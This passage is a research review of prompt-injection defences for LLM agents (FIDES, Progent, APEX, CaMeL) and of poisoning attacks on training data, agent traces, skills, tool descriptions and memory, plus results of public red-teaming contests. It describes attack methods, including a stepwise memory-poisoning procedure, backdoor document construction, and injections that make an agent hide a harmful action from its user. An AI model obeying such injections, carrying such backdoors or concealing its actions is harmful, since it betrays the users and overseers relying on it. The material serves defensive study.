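Averaged over the four settings, utility fell from 84% to 50%. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the utility lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked very little and GPT-4o often mixed up the variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so part of the loss comes from the model and should shrink as models improve. Another part is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

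In this test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. Most developers could not label fields this well, because outside a benchmark they have to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

### Progent and written privileges

Progent puts a check between an existing agent and its tools, without splitting the agent or labeling its data. The check uses a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

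A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new lists. Let A(P) be the set of calls that list P allows. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can hold together, then tests whether

A(new list) ⊆ A(old list).

Progent adopts a new list automatically if it only removes permissions, but someone must approve a list that would allow any additional call.

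In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. Their system, Progent, at first allows only a search for that email. The task is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages, and the user approves. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent limits posts to that name without requesting approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that writes the rules, the solver detects a new permission and Progent requests the user's approval.

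In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it, and the agent lost little utility. The first list alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues give no figures for time or tokens, but every task needs at least one extra model call to write the rules.

Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but in these tests the software approved every request automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack success rates are therefore evidence that GPT-4o writes sensible rules, and the guarantee didn't contribute to them. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop them.

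### APEX and checks at the moment of action

*APEX* (October 2026) also fixes the agent's authority in advance, but in more detail. A language model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and how each value in them must be derived. If the user asks the email assistant to pay the largest bill in the inbox, the contract allows one payment, whose amount and account number must come from the invoice with the highest total. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX derives the values again from its own record of tool results and refuses the payment if they don't match the proposed ones.

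APEX also marks pieces of untrusted text that the task doesn't need, such as an account number in an unrelated email, by replacing them with random strings. If one of these strings appears in a proposed action, the agent has used text it had no reason to use, and APEX blocks the action. APEX can then correct the action or hand the remaining work to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't read the injection.

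APEX is claimed to reject every action the user didn't authorise. The guarantee assumes that the contract matches the user's request, that the records are accurate, and that a language model chooses correctly when several values would fit.

### The defences on the same model

*APEX* compares these defences (except FIDES) on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its figures are easier to compare than those from separate papers. The table also includes spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text, for contrast.

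| Defence | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 94.9% | 87.0% | 0.2% | 51.1% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 74.9% | 1.1% | 13.8% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 77.7% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, Spotlighting, which simply marks untrusted text, scores better than CaMeL on every measure. However, the attacks in this test were fixed, and Spotlighting failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. If simple marking already stops a fixed attack, that attack can't be used to measure how much protection a stronger defence adds.

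ASB shows the differences between the defences more clearly because it offers the agent attackers' tools alongside genuine ones. There, 14.3% of attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 3.9% in its developers' own test, and the share of ordinary ASB tasks the agent completed fell from 88% to 53%. Shi and colleagues had already found that most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools.

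A low attack success rate doesn't show which part of a system stopped the attacks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) therefore records separately whether the model refused, stopped partway, went ahead but was blocked by the surrounding software, or succeeded. A company choosing between better training and stricter rules needs that breakdown. Shi and colleagues provide a rougher one by adding Progent to models that were already resistant. The attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, so the rules blocked most of the attacks that the model failed to resist.

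There is little evidence on how much time and how many tokens these defenses use. CaMeL and FIDES need another model call each time the quarantined model reads something. On ASB, APEX used about as many tokens as Spotlighting. It used more tokens on two benchmarks of other kinds of tool, mainly because of the planted markers and the work after a refusal.

### Adaptive attacks on the rules

Rewording an injection shouldn't help against a rule that doesn't depend on the wording. An attacker who knows the defence has to look for a harmful action that the rules permit, a wrong label, or a language model that helps write the rules.

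Shi and colleagues tried the last of these on Progent. They used an automated attack program, AgentVigil, and two injections that asked the model to widen the permissions, again with every request approved. The attack success rate rose only slightly. FIDES's main test used only a fixed attack.

*APEX* reports the toughest test, in which AutoDojo, an automated attacker, refined injections on part of ASB. The attack success rate rose from 41% to 86% without a defence and from 11% to 26% with CaMeL, but stayed at 0% with APEX. The CaMeL result is surprising because a refined injection can't change a program that the planning model wrote before the agent read the injection. The attacks may have worked through values in calls that the program already contained, or this version of CaMeL may have differed from the original. APEX's developers reported the 0% result themselves, and AutoDojo doesn't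 specifically look for requests that produce a bad contract.

### False content in permitted actions

An attacker can often do harm without making the agent take an unauthorised action. Costa and colleagues describe a request to summarise three emails and send the summary on Slack. FIDES ensures that the summary goes to the right person, but one of the emails can still cause the quarantined model to return an empty or false summary. A stricter policy could require the text itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of outside mail.

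APEX has the same gap. Its developers exclude cases in which the user authorised both the action and its source, such as a reply based on an email thread that the attacker wrote. In the largest-bill example, a stranger could send a false invoice bigger than all the others, and the contract would require the agent to pay it.

Shi and colleagues reply that some of these attacks aren't really attacks on the agent. Someone who controls a hotel's listing can lie in it, and the lie would deceive a human reader too. This argument is reasonable for a false listing, but less so for an instruction that makes a model leave out half of a summary, since a person reading the same email would ignore it. Better-trained models are the natural defence against such instructions. For payments, a specific rule such as the contact list can still catch a false account number.

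### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some requests can't be turned into a plan in advance. *APEX* concedes that a contract can't fully express "execute the TODOs in this email", because the user has left the choice of actions to the email's contents. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks and found that in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, about 43% of chat tasks and 44% of banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. A fixed plan therefore rules out nearly half of a banking agent's tasks, though it may lose little for an office assistant.

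FIDES reduces the loss by limiting how much information reaches the planning model. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create the event, and the quarantined model fills in the details without showing them to the planning model. The untrusted answer still influences an action, but a stranger can hardly fit an instruction into a yes or no. A policy can therefore reasonably allow the action, although the stranger can still cause a false calendar entry.

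This works when the user can list the possible actions beforehand. Progent's approach is more flexible for a to-do list, which could contain any task, because the agent can ask a person for new permissions as it works. *APEX* proposes something similar as future work, with limits on who may supply instructions and user approval when those limits change.

### Who writes the rules

All these defences depend on rules or labels that someone must get right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent might loosen its own rules after reading a hostile tool result. The solver in Progent's current version deals with the second problem as long as someone checks the requests it flags.

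The first problem, writing the rules, is harder. On ASB, hand-written rules cut the attack success rate to 0%, compared with 3.9% for rules written by a language model, but few companies could write rules for every request a user might make. To limit the damage from a badly written automatic rule, Progent lets an organisation write a few permanent rules that the automatic ones can't override, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum. Rules are even harder to express for other kinds of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, leaves out CaMeL's data policies. Instead, it restricts how the agent may call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks there.

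Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted have a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues describe a system that trusts mail from inside the company. An attacker who works there, or who takes over an employee's account, gets past every rule aimed at untrusted sources. The company could treat internal mail as untrusted too, but its agents would refuse many ordinary requests from staff.

### Approval by habit

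When a rule doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can exploit this by making a harmful request look routine. The Frontier Model Forum describes prompts that users click through as an "illusion of oversight". It adds that checking each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

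One response is to ask users for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval. No attacks succeeded when a reviewer checked the initial list of rules and each change that needed approval, while 1.0% succeeded when the software approved everything. In this test, even a user who approved every request would have been only slightly less secure.

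Shi and colleagues assumed an unusually security-aware reviewer, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. The experiment therefore measures what careful review can achieve, but not how many people would still review carefully after weeks of harmless requests. Prompting users less often may keep them more attentive, but it also gives them less practice at spotting a bad request.

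Developers can also take some decisions away from the user. Progent can deny every new permission automatically, which was the safest of its fully automatic settings, or approve requests only for tools that read trusted local data. The owner of the email assistant might let it read new folders without asking but require that new payees be added on the bank's own website. Approving a request out of habit would then not be enough to send money to a stranger, though paying a new plumber would take a few minutes longer.

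## Experiments in poisoning training data and memory

Limiting an agent's actions and training it to resist prompt injection both address hostile text that reaches the agent during a task. An attacker can also plant the text earlier, in the agent's training data or memory.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly public text, changes the model's weights. So does fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a job with a smaller set of examples. Installed skills, tool descriptions, long-term memory and retrieval stores (collections of documents that the agent searches) change only what the model reads, not its weights. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of an agent, in which the model's parameters are fixed, while memory and skills are outside files that software copies into the model's input. The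 distinction matters most once somebody discovers the attack. The owner of the email assistant can delete a false note or uninstall a skill, but the developer can't delete a backdoor in the weights this way and has to train the model further or go back to a clean copy.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the poison in a pretraining set as a percentage, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack required a fixed percentage, an attacker would have to publish more poisoned documents to affect a larger model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough even as models grew.

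Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

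Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test for it, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

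With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so at the standard ratio 250 of them made up

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × number of parameters)

of the training text, which is 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text gave it no protection. For that model, a share of 0.1% would have meant 260 million poisoned tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack needed.

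Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples changed the number of poisoned examples required only slightly.

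Gibberish suits this kind of experiment because researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions. Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest things a backdoor could do. To make the email assistant pay a certain account, an attacker would have to teach the model to recognise a situation, choose a tool and fill in the right values. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more examples. They also didn't put the pretrained models through the safety training that a commercial model receives, and they say they haven't demonstrated an attack from start to finish. The experiment is strong evidence that a larger training set doesn't dilute this kind of poison, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but weak evidence that 250 web pages could hijack a commercial agent.

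### From the web into the training set

Souly and colleagues added the documents to the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them there through the web. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical. The best-known route, now an old one, is to buy expired domains that a published dataset still lists. The dataset's publisher can block this by recording a checksum for each page, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. Developers can then discard any page that no longer matches, but they will also lose harmless pages that their owners have edited. A checksum also does not catch a page that was already malicious when the publisher first listed it.

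According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 research also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of DOLMA, an open training set. That is far more than the shares of poisoned data in the 250-document experiment.

A program could write and publish 250 pages in an afternoon, so an automated attacker could easily produce enough poisoned text. Only field observation can establish whether anyone already does this to reach training crawlers. The harder step may be getting the pages through the cleaning that developers do between crawling and training. Removing exact duplicates would not have caught the poisoned documents in these experiments, because each had its own opening and its own random tokens. A filter for text quality might well have caught them, because they ended in hundreds of random tokens, but an attacker who wanted to teach a plausible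 action wouldn't need gibberish. Filters that search for the unwanted behaviour can also miss poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who got a model to learn a response that never appeared in its training text.

### Poisoned records of agent behaviour

Many developers train a small agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of a larger agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of poisoning some of these traces. One training set held 4,000 traces from a simulated shop's customer service. In each poisoned trace, the agent met a harmless-looking trigger and then called a tool that sent the customer's details to an outside server.

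The attack had a sharp threshold. With 40 poisoned traces, the trained agent never leaked data when it met the trigger. It leaked data in 1% of tasks with 80 poisoned traces and in 97% with 100. On web browsing, with 45,000 recorded steps, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned steps and reached a 99% success rate at 454. Boisvert and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed in each setting, so their experiments, unlike the pretraining experiment, can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only performance would see nothing wrong.

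The attacker doesn't need access to the dataset. In a second attack, the researchers put a prompt injection in a web page or a tool's output, where the larger agent would read it while recording traces. When that agent obeyed, its mistake went into the small agent's training set as an example to imitate. On the web tasks, the poisoned traces had to pass two checks by language models, one that described each trace's goal and one that judged its quality. Training on the traces taught the small agent to obey the same injection, which it did in 100% of customer service tasks and 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41%. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since before training the agent could complete only 23% of the customer service tasks and under 1% of the web tasks.

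The attacker's goal and the wording of the trigger also affect how well the poison works. When the goal was to send the browsing agent to the attacker's website, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its users' tasks, which an owner would soon notice. With the same amount of poisoned data, a trigger made of random characters succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 98% for one that read like normal page text. These differences are another reason not to apply the figure of 250 to other backdoors.

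### Filtering and later training

Boisvert and colleagues tried to remove the poisoned traces with four guard models. The table shows the results for traces that contained a visible prompt injection, which should be easier to spot.

| Guard model | Web: poison caught | Web: false positives | Customer service: poison caught | Customer service: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
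| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

AprielGuard let through more than 370 poisoned steps in the web data despite a seemingly respectable result, and 225 had been enough for the direct attack to begin working. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would have left 158 poisoned customer service traces, more than the 100 that had produced a 97% attack success rate. It also flagged half the clean data, because customer service records contain many addresses and card numbers. No guard caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces, which contained no injection. The attacker in these tests did not try to evade the guards.

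A developer can also compare a model's weights before and after training. Watch the Weights, a published detector, computes

change = weights after fine-tuning − weights of the base model,

finds the main directions of that change, and flags any task in which the model's internal activity follows those directions unusually closely. It flagged every attack in Boisvert and colleagues' test. It also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so its warnings were useless. The researchers blame the data that taught the detector what normal activity looks like, which differed from the agent's real tasks. A developer with better data might get a better result. But someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor may have no clean version to compare it with.

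Further training on clean data weakened one backdoor but had little effect on others. In the Pythia experiment, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service tasks and every time in web tasks after thousands of clean examples. However, a very high share of these models' earlier training examples, between a quarter and half, had been poisoned.

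Reinforcement learning didn't help either. Over three rounds on 200 clean tasks, the agent's task completion rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and the trigger never appeared, so nothing in the training discouraged the leak.

Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on whether safety training removes backdoors inconclusive. They cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived two common forms of safety training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers had added those backdoors after pretraining. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training will remove a backdoor. The mathematical results on undetectable backdoors also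 mean that a developer can't rely on tests alone when the model's supplier is untrustworthy.

### Skills and tool descriptions

An agent skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, and often some scripts, that tell an agent how to do something, such as making presentations. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it loads the rest when it judges the skill relevant. Many skills come from strangers through public marketplaces.

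*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains why most defences against prompt injection fit skills badly. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help when a skill file consists entirely of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Designs like CaMeL, which take the plan from the user's request alone, have a similar problem, because skills are meant to add steps that the user didn't spell out.

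One example in *Skill-Inject* is a presentation skill that tells the agent to copy each finished file to a backup server. This is good practice if the company owns the server, but theft if the attacker does. The paper therefore tests such ambiguous instructions with a company policy that permits or forbids them. It also tests instructions that no agent should ever follow. Across 202 pairings of an injection with a task, attack success rates were as high as 80%. Schmotz and colleagues also allowed five tries for each plainly harmful instruction, varying the skill, the task and the position of the hostile line. On most models, more than half of these injections worked at least once.

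In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on malicious skills collected from public sources and found that the agents refused or ignored most of the hostile instructions. They then built a subtler, automated attacker that succeeds more often. It hides the harmful code in a helper script and rewrites the skill's instructions so that running the script looks like a normal first step. A second agent uses the skill, a third checks whether the hidden code ran, and the attacker revises the instructions after each failure.

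*PhantomSkill* (2026) shows a similar gap between crude and disguised attacks. Plain hostile instructions in the skill file never worked on the coding agents it tested. Malicious code embedded in a script that still did its advertised job succeeded 58.8% of the time, and the agent gave a warning in 11.4% of cases.

An agent that resists injections on web pages may still be vulnerable to poisoned skills. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), none of 140 hand-written injections worked in a browser, but the same model weights could fail against hand-written poisoned coding skills. The benchmark doesn't measure how common poisoned skills are in real marketplaces.

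Attackers can use tool descriptions in much the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, including those from outside developers. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested three MCP applications with a genuine tool and a malicious one that had almost the same name. All three consistently chose the malicious tool, because they selected by name and didn't check who had supplied it. But in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), success rates for poisoned tool descriptions ranged from 0% to 100% across seven MCP applications.

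Checking who supplied a skill would stop an impostor but not a dishonest author. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, points out that digital signatures, checksums and records of origin make a component's history easier to trace but don't show that it behaves safely. A matching checksum shows only that the skill hasn't changed since its author published it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that one malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically, and that file checks can't detect harm that lies in the meaning of the instructions.

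Watching what the agent does with a skill has shown more promise. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 139 cases built from *Skill-Inject*. Without a defence, the agent attempted the hostile action in 36.0% of cases. A written security policy reduced this to 26.6%, and a second agent running the same model, called a guardian, reduced it to 12.9%. The agent completed slightly more user tasks with the guardian than without it. The test used a fixed set of injections, so it doesn't show how the guardian would do against an attacker like *SkillJect*'s.

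### How false memories get in

With both memory and retrieval stores, software searches for the entries closest to the current request and adds them to the model's input. An attacker therefore has to get text into the store and make sure the search finds it. Early papers such as AgentPoison (2024) skipped the first step by assuming that the attacker could write to the store directly.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped that assumption. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user's account on an agent whose users all share one memory. In a hospital system, it would work like this:

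1. The attacker asks a routine question about patient A and adds a remark that A's records have moved to patient B's file.
2. The agent answers from B's file and stores the question along with its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. The agent imitates its stored reasoning, so it eventually makes the same mistake without any remark.
4. A doctor asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the stored examples, follows them, and returns B's data.

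The attacker sent 10 to 15 questions for each target. Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of these questions planted a false record, and the agent later gave the attacker's answer to 76.8% of the victims' questions. That share ranged from 57% for one set of hospital records to 99% for online shopping.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack on a memory that already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient under attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to under 7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53% to zero, although the agent still stored nearly all the false records. Dong and colleagues had also mixed in legitimate questions, but none about the patient under attack, so the agent's search was more likely to return the poisoned records.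 The repeat test used only one pair of patients and, in the main comparison, two poisoned questions. Its results suggest that MINJA is most dangerous when an agent is new or has few records about the attack's target.

Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA unless the attacker took over the victim's account. It would not protect the email assistant, which has one owner but stores what strangers write. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked this kind of assistant with a method they call GhostWriter. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false fact, such as a new address for a colleague. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

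A program can tune the email so that the search is likely to find it. It takes typical requests from a public collection of emails and computes

score = average of cos(E(email), E(request)) over those requests,

where E turns a text into a vector and cos is near 1 when two vectors point the same way. The program rewrites the email until the score is high enough. It doesn't need access to the victim's assistant.

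Torres and colleagues tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. About 98% of the false facts entered memory, and the attack then changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time. The lowest rate, 28%, was for a system that stores past actions as examples rather than as facts. *MemPoison* (2026) reports similar numbers for ten other agents, where poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user.

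### Reviewing what an agent remembers

Prompt injection filters mostly look for commands, so they can miss false memories that contain none. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of the GhostWriter messages. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages that contained commands but only 6% of those that contained false statements or polite requests. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested detection prompts against MINJA. A prompt that described the patient swap caught 131 of 135 attacks on one hospital agent but none of those on the shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 53 of 135 attacks on the shopping agent, but on the hospital agent it flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

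Torres and colleagues instead review each item before the assistant stores it. In their strictest version, a language model scores the item from 0 to 1 on seven points. The software rejects it at once if the score for harmlessness is below 0.6. Otherwise it computes

F = 0.6 × (average of sensitivity and source) + 0.4 × (average of the other four scores)

and rejects anything below 0.4. The source score is a simple record of origin: 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.3 for a client and 0 for an unknown outsider. A second model then checks whether the item has manipulated the first.

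With three of the four models, this review let in about 15% of the false memories on average, but with Llama 3.1 8B it let in 77%, so its effectiveness depends on the model that performs it. A second screen, which checks memories again when the assistant retrieves them, brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The assistant's answers became only slightly less accurate.

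These results come from tests in which the attackers knew nothing about the review. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formula by intuition, and an attacker inside the company would start with a source score of 0.8. The review could also reject an honest supplier's notice of a new bank account, since that looks exactly like an attack. Sunil and colleagues had trouble setting the threshold for their own trust scores. It blocked every entry when too strict and missed subtle attacks when too loose.

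Ruan and colleagues' system, HARD, automates the defender's work. It collects attacks that succeeded, has a language model work out which part of the defence failed, and rewrites that part. On new test cases, static attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time through poisoned memory and 10.2% through poisoned skills. With memory under attack, the agent completed 86% of its tasks, up from 56%. Ruan and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, but only through the user's own prompt, so HARD's results for memory and skills don't cover an attacker who studies the defence.

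Removing duplicates stops some memory attacks. Torres and colleagues note that one earlier method, Zombie Agents, has to store the same text hundreds of times, which a simple duplicate check would prevent, but GhostWriter needs only one email. Storing less would also help, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that writing and retrieving a lot, which makes memory useful on long tasks, also gives attackers more openings.

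David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia recommends in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that every memory carry a record of its source and date, and that doubtful ones expire. Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm, but as Dong and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant one just before the victim's request. Kasabji also wants a person to approve payments and other irreversible actions. The email assistant's contact-list rule would also stop a payment based on a false memory, as long as the assistant can't edit the list.

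## Tests of released agents by competitors and developers

Many of the experiments described so far tested small open models against attacks set up by a few researchers. Public contests and developers' own tests expose commercial models to many more attackers. Most still use simulated inboxes and tools, so they test a product's model without some of the product's other protections.

### Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge

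Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people win money for breaking AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The targets were agents built on 22 leading models, some not yet released, in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records in one workplace, and make a sales agent sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price in another.

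Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could write to the agent as its user or plant text in the data it read. An automated judge scored each attempt, and experts from the British and American government institutes ruled on appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a target.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly, and at least once on each goal. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a recorded talk about the contest, gives rounder numbers: 50 agents, more than 2 million chats and one violation per 25 chats. However, the talk's totals work out to about one in 33, so the paper's figures are preferable.

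The paper also gives success rates per user session, which are higher. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed by the user. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The planted-text rates are the relevant ones for the owner of the email assistant, who has to worry mainly about that kind of attack. Part of the gap may exist because some scenarios suited one kind of attack better than the other.

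The organisers then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One template, which needed only a new harmful request inserted each time, worked for 58% of the goals on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Gray Swan built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of goals when each goal was tried with one attack, and most failed on nearly all goals when each was tried with ten. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks, so they are weak evidence of how hard the attacks were to find. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally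 harder to attack.

### Injections that leave no sign in the answer

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan contest, in which an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no hint of it, so the user had no reason to investigate. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

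In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the agent's final answer concealed it. The contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini failed at least once in all 37. These rates are lower than the rates of hijacking because an attack counted as a success only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those cases. Opus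 4.5 hid it in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action.

In other ways the rules favoured the attacker. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which tool call they had to produce. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters, and most models ran without their reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This seems too strong, because a better attacker could have done better under the same rules. Successes also rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of weaknesses when the contest closed.

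Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. As with GCG's strings, attacks developed on a weak free model were of little use against the strongest target. An attacker who gets past the strongest model can probably use the same attack on almost any other.

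In the most successful template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant contributed all 63 versions. Many of the attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally worked against.

### LLMail-Inject and the email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a stranger's email could make an AI assistant follow the stranger's instructions. Participants wrote a message to a simulated email assistant, whose user then asked for a summary of recent mail or information about a project. To win, the message had to reach the model, get past a defence, and make the assistant send specified text to a specified recipient. In the hardest task, that text had to include a confidential profit forecast from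 another message.

Participants knew how each defence worked in general but not its exact settings. They couldn't see the assistant's reply, but the website showed them which steps their message had completed. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase completed every step. The defences created a tradeoff for attackers, because blunt instructions were more likely to work on the model but also easier to detect. Of the messages that a detector caught, 19% would have made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection.

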